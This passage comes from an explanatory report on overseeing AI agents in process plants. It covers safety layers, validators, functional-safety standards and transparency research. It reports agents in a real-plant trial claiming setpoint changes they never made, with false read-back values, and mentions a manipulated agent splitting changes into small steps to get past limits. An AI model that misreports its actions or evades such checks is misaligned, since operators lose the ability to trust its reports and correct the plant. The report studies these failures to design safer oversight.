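The operator most needs the row on evidence against the belief, but that is also the row the agent is most likely to get wrong. An agent that had given the replacement its proper weight would probably not have moved the water. The row that assumes the sensor is right avoids this problem because ordinary software can calculate it from the reading, without relying on the agent.

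A single percentage is not enough to convey an agent's uncertainty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's uncertainty about the state of the world, about the consequences of an action and about its own reasoning. If the screen showed "85% confident", the operator could not tell whether that was the chance that B was at 80 °C, the chance that B would be safe with 70 m³/h, or the chance that the whole plan made sense.

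A standard could make part of this testable. For example, if an agent bases a setpoint on a value more than 3 °C away from the instrument reading, the standard could require both values to appear at least two minutes before the change. Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones would be much harder. Heiko Claussen, who leads AI technology at AspenTech, a maker of optimizers, told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller would be "just making up something". His company's product bases its answers on simulations instead. In the Korean plant trial, *Narrow and Deep*, one agent supplied false read-back values for changes it had never made.

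### Less reliance on the person watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument against depending on a human monitor, mainly with process plants in mind. She argued that designers automate whatever is easy enough to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who is also expected to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

The first difficulty is that people cannot watch a quiet process for long. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm system has to monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

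The operator also cannot verify each decision in real time, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than a person. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She was writing about decisions that designers could fully specify. An AI agent's diagnosis doesn't follow specified rules, so even a very fast checker would have nothing exact to compare it with.

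Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long period of only monitoring. Experienced operators change a process smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Knowledge of the process also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. She reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation of operators would not have.

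Operators then have to take over when it is hardest to do so. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly cannot prepare this way, and something is probably already wrong with the plant. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it, as the agent did when it gave reactor B more and more water to offset scale. In the invented plant, an operator has only six minutes after the alarm to detect, diagnose and respond.

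Engineers have seen some of this with optimizers. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that operators became rusty as their processes moved to "autopilot". The practitioner quoted by Control Global said operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move things once MPC is out of service.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can review them, and it keeps asking for approval, so people begin to approve without looking closely. The more they use the agent, the less they practice the judgment they need to catch its mistakes. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval even more likely.

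Their evidence comes largely from chatbots, coding assistants and users' own accounts. Plant operators work in shifts, have formal training and get alarms that don't depend on the agent, so the effects could be weaker for them. The training loop would arise only if the supplier used operators' approvals as training data. The claim about lost skill is better supported for plants, because it matches what practitioners say about optimizers.

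Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that better displays will solve the problem. They consider better tools necessary but insufficient. A person needs attention and judgment to use an explanation, and an explanation can discourage both. An operator who reads "B's sensor reads 4 °C high" before thinking about the reactor may simply accept it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, making people record their own judgment first. In the invented plant, the operator would enter an estimate of B's temperature before seeing the agent's.

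They also propose inserting known errors into the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge thought artificially increasing the computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would then stop trusting it. A plant could avoid that conflict by inserting the errors in simulator exercises. Both papers favor regular practice without the automation, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

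Neither paper calls for removing people from the process. Most proposals to change the agent's authority come from elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals once the agent has proved reliable. Liu and Xu would let AI decide alone only in low-risk tasks and restrict it to a supporting role in high-risk ones. Research on building equipment already takes a similar approach. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found no cases in which a language model issued safety-relevant commands without human oversight.

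Limiting the agent's authority can give the operator more time. If the agent could take no more than 10 m³/h from B in total without approval, B would warm by about 0.17 °C a minute, and the alarm would come after 36 minutes instead of 12. The shutdown would follow 30 minutes after the alarm. Because extra cooling takes four minutes to work, the operator would have 26 minutes to act. The limit would have to apply to the total, because three separate cuts of 10 m³/h would recreate the original problem.

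Approval for larger cuts is weaker protection than it sounds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. The missing minus sign that sped up a motor in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment was such an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. If the operator approves a bad transfer, the blame may also shift from the supplier to the operator. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented.

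Commercial pressure favors the opposite. Honeywell's Experion Cognition is meant to increase each operator's range of responsibilities, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. An operator watching four reactors instead of two would know less about each when one needed intervention. Honeywell's best answer is earlier warning. Ford reports that Honeywell's advisory product predicted possible alarms up to 10 minutes ahead at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur. Ten extra minutes would help a great deal at reactor B, provided the warning came from something that didn't share the agent's mistake.

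### Where the views meet and where they divide

An owner can combine these views, and most of the people named here already do. Koelemij wants AI to be bounded, monitored and overridable. Ford wants clear limits, operators who understand the system, and authority that grows only as the system proves reliable. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on autonomy among their remedies. The two-reactor plant could cap the agent's cuts at 10 m³/h, show both temperatures for B and have operators divide the water by hand for part of each shift.

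The three views differ on which of these measures an owner can safely omit. Hand control reduces production somewhat, and every new display takes some of the operator's attention. Answering three factual questions would largely settle how much each measure is worth.

1. Do fixed limits contain the errors that matter? In the invented plant they prevented an overheated reactor but not a needless shutdown, so the answer depends partly on how much an owner minds the shutdown. Trials of agents on real and simulated plants show which mistakes get through.
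2. Does showing an agent's reasoning help operators? It could lead them to question the belief about B's sensor, or it could persuade them that the belief is true. Transparency experiments have measured both effects.
3. Can people notice a failure and recover in time? For reactor B, that means within six minutes of the ordinary alarm, or within 18 if an alarm sounds as soon as the agent and the sensor disagree. Takeover experiments give some idea of whether either is long enough.

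## Can fixed limits contain an agent's mistakes?

The argument for fixed limits is that ordinary software can keep an agent's actions harmless, whatever the agent believes about the plant. Most of the evidence comes from one real air-handling plant, two simulated plants, and two gas power plants where the supplier let its language model decide very little.

### The checks between the agent and the controller

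Younghwan Joo and Sung-il Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research ran the real-plant trial and describe it in *Narrow and Deep*. Their agent can change the plant only through one program, which they call the safety layer. The program runs the same checks on every command, in the same order:

1. The setpoint must be on the list of tags that the agent may write in that run. A tag is a named point in the control system, such as a supply-air temperature.
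2. The new value must lie within the permitted range.
3. No person may have written to the plant recently.
4. The change must satisfy the limits that the plant's software applies to automated changes. These cover the absolute value, the size of one step, the change per hour, the cumulative change and the waiting time between changes.

If the command passes, the program writes the value, reads it back and logs the result. It logs refused commands too.

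Each check deals with a different kind of mistake. In the invented plant with two reactors, the list of tags would stop an agent that tried to solve a cooling problem by changing the feed. The range would stop an agent that entered 1,000 m³/h when it meant 100. A step limit would stop a sudden move from 140 to 60, which the range allows. The cumulative limit is for an agent that makes the same change in eight small steps, like the manipulated agent Koelemij describes.

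The waiting time matters because plants respond slowly. The test chamber in the Korean plant takes about three hours to show most of its response to a new air temperature. An agent that checked after ten minutes, saw almost no effect and tried again could make several changes before the first had taken effect.

The check for human action helps when an operator types 100 for reactor B and the agent would otherwise write 70 again five minutes later. A 30-minute lockout would keep the agent from overwriting the operator's value, but somebody would still have to switch the agent off or correct it before the lockout ended.

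These checks don't depend on the agent's reason for a change, so they work with any AI model but can't detect a bad reason.

### Fourteen runs on a real plant

Joo and Kim gave agents two jobs at the Korean plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry, raising its dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could adjust a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. It could adjust the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C.

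Most of the trial used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol also did the dew-point job. The researchers told the agent its goal, but it had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could use and what the limits were.

The agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
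| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |
| Value outside the permitted range | 0 |

The permitted range, probably the first limit most people would think of, blocked nothing. The list of tags did most of the blocking, and an ordinary system of access rights could do the same.

The 41% refusal rate isn't an error rate, because 11 of the 15 commands for forbidden setpoints concerned the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance advises adjusting together with the supply air. The agent was following sensible advice that the rules of the run forbade. An agent that knew its limits beforehand would probably send fewer forbidden commands. Still, as Joo and Kim point out, without the layer the forbidden commands would have gone to the controller.

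The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs reached it after 57 to 65 minutes. The two failed runs started after other users' daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither run shows whether the target was reachable.

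Limits can also keep an agent from completing its task. The cumulative limit let the agent move the supply-air setpoint by 3 °C in total, which warmed the chamber by only about 0.5 °C. That was inside the target band but short of the 0.6 °C the researchers had asked for. In one temperature run, the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

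The trial did not test the check for human action, because nobody else wrote to the plant during any run and the check had nothing to refuse. The trial also had only 14 runs. If they were all alike, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

### Setpoint changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. In the worst case, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant both times.

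The safety layer worked correctly throughout that run, but it had nothing to refuse. Fixed limits restrict an agent's actions, so an agent cannot break them by failing to act. In the test chamber, this failure wasted a few hours. If reactor B were warming and its agent reported extra cooling it had never requested, the operator might wait for an improvement that would not come.

Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims had support. They counted a claim as unsupported if neither the prompt nor the tool outputs in that turn backed it up, so some unsupported claims may have been true.

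| Model and conditions | Unsupported claims in a run |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, across its runs | 24–68% |
| GLM-5.2, with current readings in each prompt and a reminder to use a tool | 31–38% |
| GLM-5.2, same arrangement without that help | 47–59% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4–19% |

The better model checked the plant's readings in every turn, while GLM-5.2 often described the plant without checking them. Supplying the readings seemed to help, although those runs were also shorter.

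Language models also did the scoring, and the main judge was gpt-5.6-sol itself. This would be a serious problem if a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had disagreed with it, but the two agreed closely on which runs had the most unsupported claims. They agreed less on individual turns, so the gap between the models is more credible than any exact percentage.

Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. An owner could also have a program compare the two. Fixed logic can detect a mismatch between five reported changes and no logged commands, and this comparison would have exposed the problem long before three hours had passed.

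The live runs tested whether agents could reach a target. To test their diagnoses, the researchers replayed nine problems from the plant's records to four models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters. Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. The agents avoided it in 60.5% of trials when they had only the names and units shown on the plant's display, and in 80.2% when they had a 45,000-character description of the plant, though that description largely stated the answers to some problems. GLM-5.2 did much better than the average, at 97.8%.

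On average, a well-briefed agent still drew the tempting wrong conclusion about one time in five. The agents also searched the plant's operating journal in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials that offered the search tool. An agent that never opened the maintenance note about reactor B's replaced sensor, or remembered only half of it, could easily distrust a good instrument while obeying every limit.

### Testing a plan before carrying it out

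A range check treats 70 m³/h the same way whether reactor B is cold or close to shutdown. A validator can do better by testing a proposal against the plant's current state. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built such a system at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. It handles a fault in these steps:

1. A conventional monitoring program detects and names the fault.
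2. A language model chooses a state that the plant should move to, using a database of equipment, operating states and limits.
3. A second call to the model chooses the valves, pumps or setpoints that would get it there.
4. A simulator applies the plan to a copy of the plant that has the same fault.
5. Fixed rules check the result against interlocks and operating limits, and also check the recovery time and how fast the valves and pumps would have to move.
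6. A rejected plan goes back to the model, and the fallback takes over if no acceptable plan arrives in time.

The team tried this on two simulated plants. One was a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps, modeled on laboratory equipment in Hamburg, and the other was a stirred reactor that needs cooling. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
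|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogged line | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

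These figures measure how often the agents were useful, not how often the plant was safe. In the reactor tests, a run that ended with the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant kept operating. Both models are old, and the team chose them for speed and cost, so newer ones could well score higher. GPT-4.1-mini had no failures in 50 runs with a fault on the mixing unit, but its true failure rate there could still be as high as almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

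A typical recovery took between 33 and 52 seconds, depending on the model and plant. The model needed two to four seconds for each decision, and most of the remaining time went to searching the database, running the simulation and repeating rejected attempts. Recovery was fast enough for the invented reactor B, which warms by less than half a degree in 52 seconds, but it would be far too slow for equipment that needs a response in milliseconds.

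GPT-4o-mini's errors with the faulty sensor are the closest of these results to the mistake at reactor B. The normal route through the mixing unit still worked, but the model often chose a bypass, then operated its valves and pumps perfectly. Feedback corrected only a third of the runs that needed it, and none when the cooling valve was stuck. Vyas and colleagues conclude that rejecting a plan and explaining why can correct transient errors, but not a model's inability to locate the fault.

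A bigger reason for caution is that the monitoring program identified the fault for the agents, and the simulator contained the same fault. The experiment therefore skipped diagnosis, the step at which reactor B's agent goes wrong. The team acknowledges that the simulator can only test plans against faults that somebody modeled beforehand.

If the simulator uses the agent's mistaken diagnosis, later monitoring may not reveal the mistake. A tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends comparing the plant with the forecast while a slow change takes effect. Suppose the simulator starts reactor B at the agent's figure of 80 °C and correctly predicts a rise of 0.5 °C a minute. After ten minutes, the forecast is 85 °C. The sensor reads 89 °C, but the agent subtracts 4 °C and also gets 85 °C. The mistake lowers the forecast and the corrected reading by the same amount, so they will match until the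 shutdown. A monitor that used the uncorrected reading would find the 4 °C difference immediately.

An owner could also have the simulator run every plan twice, once from the agent's figure and once from the sensor reading, and reject any plan that fails either run. The team similarly calls for validation that allows for sensor noise and errors in the plant model. This would work well for problems that someone has anticipated, such as a bad thermometer, but would offer less protection against swapped cables or an unexpected reaction in the feed.

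### Giving the model less to decide

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems, took a more restrictive approach at two power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers find out why a turbine shut down. Engineers normally do this by tracing a signal backward through the control logic, which can take a senior engineer hours. At one site, seven controllers contain about 97,000 blocks of logic.

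The company wanted to avoid wrong answers that could mislead an investigation. Plant rules also prohibited sending data outside, so everything had to run on one local server.

Its developers started with more ambitious designs. They first asked an AI model to read a 6,979-page printout of the control logic and reconstruct the connections, but only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The team then learned from the controls engineers that the engineering software could export the same information directly. Loading that export took less than ten seconds.

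In the second prototype, a language-model agent decided how to search the resulting database. The developers replaced it because engineers' questions fell into only eight types, such as what drives a signal or what lies between two blocks. In the current version, fixed code searches the database. The model classifies a question when simple rules can't, and explains the evidence after the search. It can decline a question that fits none of the eight types.

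The developers compared the two designs on 40 questions, running each question three times.

| Measure | Agent plans the search | Fixed search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Overlap between the evidence found in repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

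An overlap of 1.0 means the same question produced identical evidence every time. The agent made up to 31 database calls per question but occasionally answered without making any, much as GLM-5.2 did in the Korean plant.

The comparison somewhat favors fixed code, because the developers generated all the questions from templates for the eight types. Another language model scored the answers. Fu and Gabriel still think agents are appropriate when nobody can list the necessary steps in advance. They have not measured whether the assistant helps operators respond faster.

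The design works partly because the company does not have the assistant make the hardest judgments. The assistant has read-only access to the plant, and it shows the possible triggers of a shutdown without determining which one occurred. When the developers replayed a shutdown from October 2025, the logic indicated a possible mismatch between a valve's command and its position. A separate tool then checked the recorded measurements and found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the reported position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

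A similar assistant for reactor B could list every condition that leads to a shutdown, but it could not determine whether the temperature sensor was reading too high. An owner who wanted an AI model to judge that would again have to rely on open-ended reasoning and contain its mistakes.

### Why the shutdown stays separate

Reactor B shuts down at 95 °C even if every other check approves a bad plan. IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for the process industries, keep safety functions like this one separate from ordinary control so that one fault can't both create a danger and disable the protection against it.

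Suppose B reaches its shutdown temperature once every ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in 100. If the two events are independent, B will overheat without protection about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the shutdown used the agent's corrected temperature. In the water-transfer example, that figure reaches 95 °C only when the true temperature is 99 °C, so the shutdown would come at minute 30 instead of minute 22. The agent's mistaken belief would both cause the overheating and delay the shutdown, so the two events would not be independent and multiplying their probabilities would no longer make sense.

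Even with separation, the agent still affects safety. If its mistakes pushed B to the point of shutdown once a year instead of once in ten years, unprotected overheating would happen about once in 100 years, ten times as often as before, even though the shutdown system was just as reliable.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers this situation and sorts uses of AI by their relationship to a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

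| Level | Role of the AI | Example for reactor B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the working safety system | AI that decides when to shut B down |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers design the shutdown |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An agent that makes shutdowns more or less frequent |
| D | Outside it, and sufficiently separated to have no effect | An isolated assistant that only reads data |

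The cooling-water agent seems to belong at level C, since the report's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The agent causes additional shutdowns, and an owner who argued for level D because the agent can't disable the shutdown would be ignoring them.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes, and the requirements for an agent depend on both its class and its level. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, while Class II needs extra methods. Nobody had identified adequate methods for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. A Class III agent at level C therefore has no recognized route to acceptance, but at level D the existing standards are enough for any class.

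Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on reviewing and testing software against a specification written beforehand. The report notes that machine learning systems get much of their behavior from data instead. This makes it hard to show that a learned function is reliable enough for the safety system, which is a second reason to use fixed logic there.

TR 5469 is guidance and imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. It covers only protective functions and offers no method for AI that supplies information to users, so it doesn't help much with the operator's display. IEC 61508's existing entry on AI, which concerns fault correction, is under review.

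A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI-based system safe, which fits a plant with an agent and a separate shutdown. Part 2 will provide guidance on the same topics, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give examples, and ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

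### What gets past the limits

So far, the invented plant has had only a permitted range for each flow and a fixed total. If it also had a safety layer like the Korean one, with reasonably generous settings, the agent's transfer of 30 m³/h from B to A would produce these results.

| Check | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tags | The two cooling-water setpoints | Pass |
| Range | 60–140 m³/h | Pass, at 130 and 70 |
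| Recent human action | None in the last 30 minutes | Pass |
| Step size | At most 30 m³/h | Pass |
| Cumulative change | At most 40 m³/h | Pass |
| Waiting time | At least 10 minutes since the last change | Pass |
| Read-back | Must match the command | Pass |

Every value is allowed, so the layer carries out the mistake and logs it accurately.

Stricter settings would mostly delay the problem. With a step limit of 10 m³/h and a five-minute wait, the agent would need three moves, at minutes 0, 5 and 10. B would reach 90 °C at minute 17 instead of 12, but the operator would still have only ten minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. Capping the total at 10 m³/h would give much more time, but it would block larger transfers on days when the agent was right.

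A setpoint limit is the wrong kind of limit for containing an agent's mistakes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits on an AI system's output are usually unsuitable when the danger depends on the state of a process that takes time to respond. It suggests working out which states are recoverable and switching to a conventional controller before the process leaves them.

Restoring reactor B's water flow takes four minutes to stop the temperature rise, and B could warm another 2 °C in that time. A fixed rule could therefore return both flows to 100 m³/h whenever B's sensor reached 92 °C. It would act at minute 16, and B would peak at about 94 °C, just below the shutdown temperature. Nobody would have to know why B was warming. If the agent had been right about the sensor, the only loss would be some extra production from A.

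This is the strongest case for fixed limits in the example, and it needs only a few lines of logic. But the rule depends on an accurate sensor, and it works because engineers anticipated that B might get too little water. It would also leave B at 94 °C with its alarm still active. The operator would have to find out what happened, give B more water and decide whether to let the agent continue. If the agent still treated the sensor as faulty, it might try the same transfer again.

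The operator also has to deal with mistakes that never reach a limit, such as a transfer that wastes production for weeks, and with an agent that reports work it hasn't done. But sometimes the operator should trust the agent. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going unusually slowly, unaware that there is black ice on the road. In the Korean plant, B's dew-point sensor does read high, and the staff don't use it for judgments. An operator who saw only the flows and temperatures could override an agent that had correctly diagnosed the sensor.

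## Does showing an agent's reasoning help operators?

In the two-reactor plant, the agent believes that reactor B's sensor reads too high. The operator should accept that belief if it is correct and reject it if the sensor is sound. In experiments, seeing an agent's reasoning has helped people make both kinds of decision, but it has also made them more likely to agree with the agent whether or not it was right.

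### Three levels of transparency

The best-known model of automation transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model's three levels roughly follow the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

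| Level | What the operator sees | Display before the water transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Goal: free up cooling water for A. Next: cut B from 100 to 70 m³/h and raise A from 100 to 130. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | B's sensor reads 4 °C high, so B is at 80 °C. Basis: last spring's maintenance note and a heat calculation. Each flow must stay between 60 and 140 m³/h. |
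| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | B will settle at 84 °C or lower. No second thermometer has confirmed B's temperature. |

Level 1 alone would improve on the standard screen, because the operator would know that the agent was changing the flows. But the mistake is at Level 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that Levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. For reactor B that would be the worst combination, because the transfer looks reasonable if B is going to settle at 84 °C, and the display would leave out the belief that the forecast depends on.

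Under the model, transparency should increase trust in a reliable agent and reduce it in an unreliable one, which human-factors researchers call calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, although software could offset some of that by calculating forecasts.

The levels are hard to apply consistently. The agent's figure of 80 °C could be Level 1 (part of its current state) or Level 2 (a conclusion it has reached). Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found this kind of inconsistency in interfaces that researchers had built from the model, sometimes within a single design, and considered it premature to call the model validated. A contract that asked for "Level 2 transparency" could therefore produce very different screens.

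The operator may also need to give the agent information. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a later paper on the same model, argues for transparency in both directions once agents work more like teammates. At reactor B, the operator may know that a technician calibrated the sensor this morning. The agent needs that fact too, so the display has to accept information from the operator as well as show the agent's reasons.

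### Nuclear crews and component automation

The most relevant experiments used professional operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies in which licensed nuclear crews worked in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the operation of a whole plant.

The first two studies concerned automation of individual parts of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists five kinds of device. Two are ordinary interlocks and controllers. The other three are limitations, which keep the plant within operating values; protections, which keep it within safety-critical values; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

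These devices can confuse an operator who doesn't notice them working. Suppose a limitation at reactor B cuts the feed as the temperature approaches 89 °C. An operator who sees only that the feed is falling might suspect a failing pump and start a spare. A mark beside the feed valve showing that the limitation is active would prevent this.

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve et al., 2002) describes two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that appear to be the same two. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface showed explicitly what the automation was doing, using graphics and verbal messages, while operators using the other had to infer it. The main measure was how effectively the operators and the automation performed together.

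Skraaning and Jamieson's first experiment on transparency showed no clear effect, but it revealed what needed changing in the interface. Their second showed a clear benefit. They conclude from these first two studies that transparency appears to help with component-level automation. Because both experiments tested the same general idea, the different results suggest that the details of the display matter a great deal.

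### An agent that starts up a reactor

In the third study, from 2009, the automation ran the startup procedure for a simulated nuclear plant, from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the crew helped when something failed. Eitrheim, Skraaning and their colleagues described part of the study in a collection published by SINTEF (2010), a Norwegian research organization. Nine crews of three operators each worked through eight scenarios of up to 35 minutes, some with transparent automation displays and some without.

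Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, reproduces Jamieson's slides on what seem to be the same displays. One screen used circles to show the agent's status and the activities it planned to reach its goal, with details of the current step. Another divided the startup procedure into sectors. If the agent met a problem, it paused and held the plant where it was until an operator pressed "Continue".

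The researchers scored task performance against ideal solutions that process experts had written for each scenario. They measured situation awareness by checking whether each operator noticed meaningful changes in the relevant process values.

Skraaning and Jamieson report that the benefits from the first two studies did not reappear, with one partial exception in the awareness scores. Each crew worked under both normal staffing and an experimental arrangement in which three operators ran two plants. Awareness was highest when crews used the transparent displays under the experimental staffing. This combined effect of staffing and display had a *p*-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and an effect size (η²) of 0.058, meaning it accounted for about 6% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

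The same staffing arrangement produced lower task scores, especially in the difficult second part of each scenario. Eitrheim and colleagues suggest that operators may have maintained their overview by giving less attention to diagnosing and fixing disturbances. In the two-reactor plant, an operator who did this could explain exactly what the agent was doing with the cooling water while reactor B kept warming.

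Jamieson's slides also report that task performance was about the same with the agent as without it, while the crews became worse at detecting problems. The decline may be due to the agent, so it isn't evidence against the displays. The displays increased trust, and operators liked the overview and found the agent easier to predict. But they wanted more control, and they found the agent's strategy unclear when it paused, even though operators most need its reasons when it pauses for a fault.

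### Why the results differ

Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents. The experiments differed in too many ways to establish that transparency works for simple devices but fails for agents.

- The automation and the display changed together. The third study moved from component devices to a procedure agent, and it represented that agent on dedicated displays.
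- The third study also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.
- The crews had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, whereas interlocks and controllers are part of every operator's job.
- Researchers had already learned from one unsuccessful component display before the second experiment.

A cleaner test would keep the agent and the staffing the same and change only the display. One group of crews would see the agent's reasons next to the temperatures and flows they concern, a second would see the reasons on a separate screen, and a third would not see them.

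Overload is one plausible explanation for the third result. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe cite the 2009 experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. An interlock's status fits in a small symbol beside a valve, but an agent's plan for a startup has many steps, and the operator has to match each one to the state of the plant.

The Halden agent was also much simpler than a language-model agent. Computer scripts ran the startup, so the display could show the next steps accurately. An agent that writes and revises its own plan would give operators more to read and less reason to rely on what they read. The displays in Jamieson's slides mainly showed status and plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether a crew would catch a false diagnosis on the screen.

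### Effects on awareness and workload

Other experiments had more favorable results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work and found that transparency tended to help. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, their situation awareness and performance improved without extra workload, though the results varied with the task, the agent and how well the main display incorporated the transparency information.

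In some of the experiments, people only monitored the agent, and the review's favorable conclusion doesn't cover those experiments. For the two-reactor plant, the evidence that transparency helps is therefore strongest if the operator approves each water transfer. If the agent writes setpoints on its own, the operator's job may shift from supervising to monitoring, where the evidence is weaker.

There is less evidence on awareness than on performance. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe looked at five publications that tested the Army model. Three reported no awareness results, one found small improvements in awareness, and one found no effect.

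Workload has mostly not risen, although Chen and colleagues expected it to. One reason may be that a good explanation saves the operator from having to compare trends and look through maintenance notes to find out, for example, why B's flow has fallen. But explanations don't always save work. Bond, a human-factors scientist at Soar Technology, describes an experiment with three levels of transparency in which participants became overwhelmed as the level rose. Neither their awareness nor their performance on a fishing task changed.

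### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Most of the detailed evidence on correct reliance comes from a military task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

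For half the missions, the program showed only how it ranked the importance of each factor. For the other half, it also showed which conditions it had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students decided more accurately and quickly, reported less workload and trusted the program more.

A person can make a correct decision by accepting good advice, which researchers call a hit, or by rejecting bad advice, which they call a correct rejection. Saying that people are "more accurate" can hide this important difference. The following invented result illustrates it with 100 proposed water transfers, 75 of them good and 25 bad.

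| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good transfers accepted | 60 | 69 |
| Bad transfers rejected | 15 | 15 |
| Total correct decisions | 75 | 84 |
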